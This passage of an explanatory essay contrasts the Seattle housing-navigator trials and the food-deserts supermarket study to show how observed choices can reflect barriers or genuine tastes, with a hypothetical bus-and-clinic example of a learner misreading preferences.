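The last two rows are what we would expect from Elster's fable if families had stopped wanting to live in certain areas because they thought they could not get into them. In interviews, many described failed searches that had left them pessimistic. But pessimism about the chances of success is a belief, not a taste, and the trial does not show whether beliefs or tastes explain the survey answers.

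Among families who found a home, 17.8% of those without help and 61.0% of those with it chose a high-opportunity area. The log-odds are −1.53 and 0.45, so the barriers acted like a penalty of about two units on those areas. Bergman and colleagues point out that earlier economic models of neighbourhood choice left out such barriers and concluded that poor families strongly prefer poor neighbourhoods. The preference those models estimated was an apparent reward, which included the effect of the barriers.

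If the families were nearly indifferent between areas, so that free help was enough to change their choice, money should have changed it too. The second trial tested this by offering one group only information and financial assistance, worth about $1,090 for a typical move to a high-opportunity area. Their rate of moving to such areas rose by 8.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A lighter version of the navigators' service added 13.8 points and the full service 40.8. In the first trial, 64% of families who had received help were "very satisfied" with their new neighbourhood, compared with 46% of those who had not, though this difference falls just short of significance ($p=0.066$).

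The effect lasted among families who found a home and kept their vouchers, with a difference between the groups of 44 points at first and 36 points three years later. The decline of 7.6 points has a standard error of 7.3, so the data are consistent with no decline or with one of about 20 points.

The trial doesn't show that every family wanted to move to a high-opportunity area. Of the helped families who found a home, 39% chose one elsewhere, either because they preferred those areas or because the navigators could not remove every obstacle. The help may also have changed families' tastes. Of the helped families interviewed after moving to high-opportunity areas, 31% said the programme had strengthened their motivation to do so.

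A newer trial, the Community Choice Demonstration, gives some idea of how far the result extends beyond Seattle. Lubell, Gubits and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report*. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) offered similar services in eight regions. Among the first 596 families, 23.7% of those with the services moved to a high-opportunity area within a year, compared with 4.1% of those without them. The gain of 19.6 points is about half of Seattle's, possibly because this trial included families who were already using a voucher and so already had a home. The figures are preliminary and come mostly from a pilot period. HUD had hoped to enrol about 15,000 families by 2028, but according to the Metropolitan Council, a Minnesota regional body whose housing authority took part, it later decided to end enrolment and data collection early, on June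 30, 2026.

### Supermarkets in food deserts

Research on diet suggests the opposite. The top quarter of Americans by income buy healthier groceries than the bottom quarter, by 0.56 standard deviations on an index of dietary quality. Poor neighbourhoods also have fewer supermarkets, and many policymakers have blamed these "food deserts" for the difference in diet.

Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019), in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, used purchase records from about 61,000 households a year and the dates on which 6,721 supermarkets opened between 2004 and 2016. They compared each household's groceries before and after a supermarket opened nearby. Households did shop at the new stores, but they mostly switched from other supermarkets, and their groceries became little or no healthier. For the poorest quarter, one opening raised the index by at most about 0.02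 standard deviations. The richest quarter had 0.44 more supermarkets per postal district on average, so access to supermarkets explains at most

$$\frac{0.02\times0.44}{0.56}\approx1.5\%$$

of the difference in diet. The effects were also small in food deserts, where more than 1,000 supermarkets opened in this period, according to Route Fifty's *Eliminating Food Deserts Won’t Help Poorer Americans Eat Healthier* (2019), an article by members of the research team.

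Supermarkets are only one part of a neighbourhood, so Allcott and colleagues also followed thousands of households that moved. Those that moved to places where people ate more healthily changed their purchases only slightly. Over the few years covered by the data, differences between places accounted for no more than 2% to 3% of the gap in how healthily rich and poor households eat.

They then estimated a model of demand and simulated what the poorest quarter would buy if offered the same products and prices as the richest quarter. In the simulation, this closed about 10% of the gap. They attribute the other 90% to differences in demand.

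Groups with the same tastes can still differ in demand, however. In the model, the poorest quarter would pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories to have the healthiest diet instead of the least healthy one, and the richest quarter would pay $1.14. Willingness to pay is the value of healthy food divided by the value of a dollar, so the two groups could value healthy food equally if a dollar mattered 2.65 times as much to the poorest quarter as to the richest.

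Food prices are evidence against this explanation. Allcott and colleagues report that, apart from fresh produce, healthy food costs essentially no more than unhealthy food. A shortage of money cannot explain why a household doesn't choose a healthier loaf that costs the same. A lack of knowledge might. In their data, education accounts for about 20% of the differences in preference between income groups, and knowledge of nutrition accounts for another 14%. For foods that need preparing, a lack of time to cook might also be a reason.

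### Why the two studies found different things

Distance did not keep most households from shopping at supermarkets. The average American travels 5.2 miles to shop, and people in food deserts travel nearly 7. Households in ZIP codes with no supermarket still bought 85% of their groceries at supermarkets. A new store nearby saved them a drive but added few options, so their lack of response to it is weak evidence about their tastes. Their purchases inside supermarkets are better evidence, since both healthy and unhealthy foods were on the shelves.

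The limits on the Seattle families did affect their choices. They had a voucher that would pay the rent, but many had poor credit, little time to search and no contact with landlords in the areas concerned. Navigators helped each family with whichever of these problems it had.

The Seattle results also show how a researcher can misread a weak response. If Bergman and colleagues had tested only information and money, they would have found no significant effect and might have concluded that families liked their neighbourhoods. The response to the full service showed that something else was still limiting families' choices. Similarly, a new supermarket might not change diets if parents work too late to cook.

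If people change their behaviour soon after a limit is eased, that is stronger evidence that the limit had constrained them, provided that easing it does not also reward them for switching. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a subsidy costing $11 billion a year could lead low-income households to buy groceries as healthy as those high-income households buy. Such a change would not show that the low-income households had wanted these groceries all along, because a large enough discount can change the behaviour of people with almost any taste. The Seattle programme also favoured one kind of area, so the small effect of money alone is very important for interpreting its results.

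The studies also differ in the strength of their designs. Random assignment ensures that families who received help had the same tastes, on average, as those who did not. The supermarket study relies on the plausible assumption that stores do not open just when their neighbours' tastes change. Its sample is far larger, but its records cover only food taken home, and mostly packaged food.

### When people change slowly

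Allcott and colleagues plotted purchases for two years after each opening. They mention that Hut (2018) also found small effects on diet soon after people moved, but larger associations with local eating habits in the long run. So part of what looks like a fixed taste may be a habit that takes years to change.

Suppose a bus gives people without cars access to F. At first they prefer N by one unit, but each month their preference moves closer to that of car owners, closing a tenth of the remaining gap.

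| Months since the bus line opened | Preference for F over N | Share of visits at F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 6 | −0.06 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 24 | 0.84 | 70% |

A learner that fits a single gap to the first twelve months of visits will estimate −0.18, which implies that these people prefer N, although by the end of the year they go to F more often than not. To avoid this error, the learner needs the date each person gained access, and its estimate of the gap should vary with the time since then. Each forecast should be for a specific date, since 27% and 70% are both correct at different times. The first few months of records may not show whether the gap will level off near zero or continue towards 1, so any long-range forecast depends on an assumed curve.

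Opening the line in stages would help. If a lottery decides which villages get the bus first, the researcher can compare people who have had it for a year with people who have just got it. Both groups choose at the same time, so a popular new doctor at F would affect them equally, and the difference between their choices would show the effect of a year of access.

Even with a perfect forecast, the authority would have to decide which taste to serve. The same person prefers N in the first month and F two years later. A drawback of always deferring to the later taste is that it favours any policy that creates its own approval. If the authority had closed F instead, car owners might have grown fond of N. The authority can put off the decision by keeping both clinics open while habits settle, but it must then pay to run both.

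### When people really do want something else

A learner that always assumes shared tastes makes the opposite mistake from the one in the clinic example. Suppose people without cars prefer N by one unit because its staff speak their language, and would still prefer it if they had cars. The learner will assume they want what car owners want, and will be as wrong about the bus as a learner that mistakes the lack of a car for a dislike of F.

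| What people without cars want | What the learner assumes | Forecast share at F with a bus | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, by one unit | They prefer N by one unit | 27% | 73% |
| N, by one unit | They prefer F by one unit | 73% | 27% |

Both mistakes have been made in practice. Models of neighbourhood choice treated the difficulty of finding a home as a preference. Models of dialysis and insurance similarly treated people as rejecting options that they never had or never considered. American food policy made the opposite mistake. Michelle Obama, then First Lady, argued in 2011 that people wanted to feed their families well and only needed access to the right foods. A federal programme has since awarded nearly $200 million to improve the supply of healthy food in underserved areas. If Allcott and colleagues are right, most of the difference in diet between rich and poor would remain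 even if all these areas had the same shops and prices as rich ones.

A learner that assumes shared tastes can also mistake a refusal for a barrier. Of the Seattle families who received help, 39% settled in other areas. The learner would treat them as still facing a barrier and recommend more help or fewer choices. The Moving to Opportunity experiment in the 1990s did restrict choice by requiring one group of families to use their vouchers in low-poverty areas. According to studies that Bergman and colleagues cite, adults who moved had better mental health and their children did better economically. Those results are a reason to offer such moves, but they do not show that the families who preferred to stay were mistaken about what they wanted.

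An authority that acts on either assumption may never find out that it was wrong. If it assumes that people without cars prefer N and runs no bus to F, they will keep going to N. If it assumes that they prefer F, closes N and runs buses to F, they will all go to F, including those who prefer N. In both cases, the new records will fit the authority's assumption. To test it, the authority would have to run the bus, keep N open and wait long enough for habits to change.
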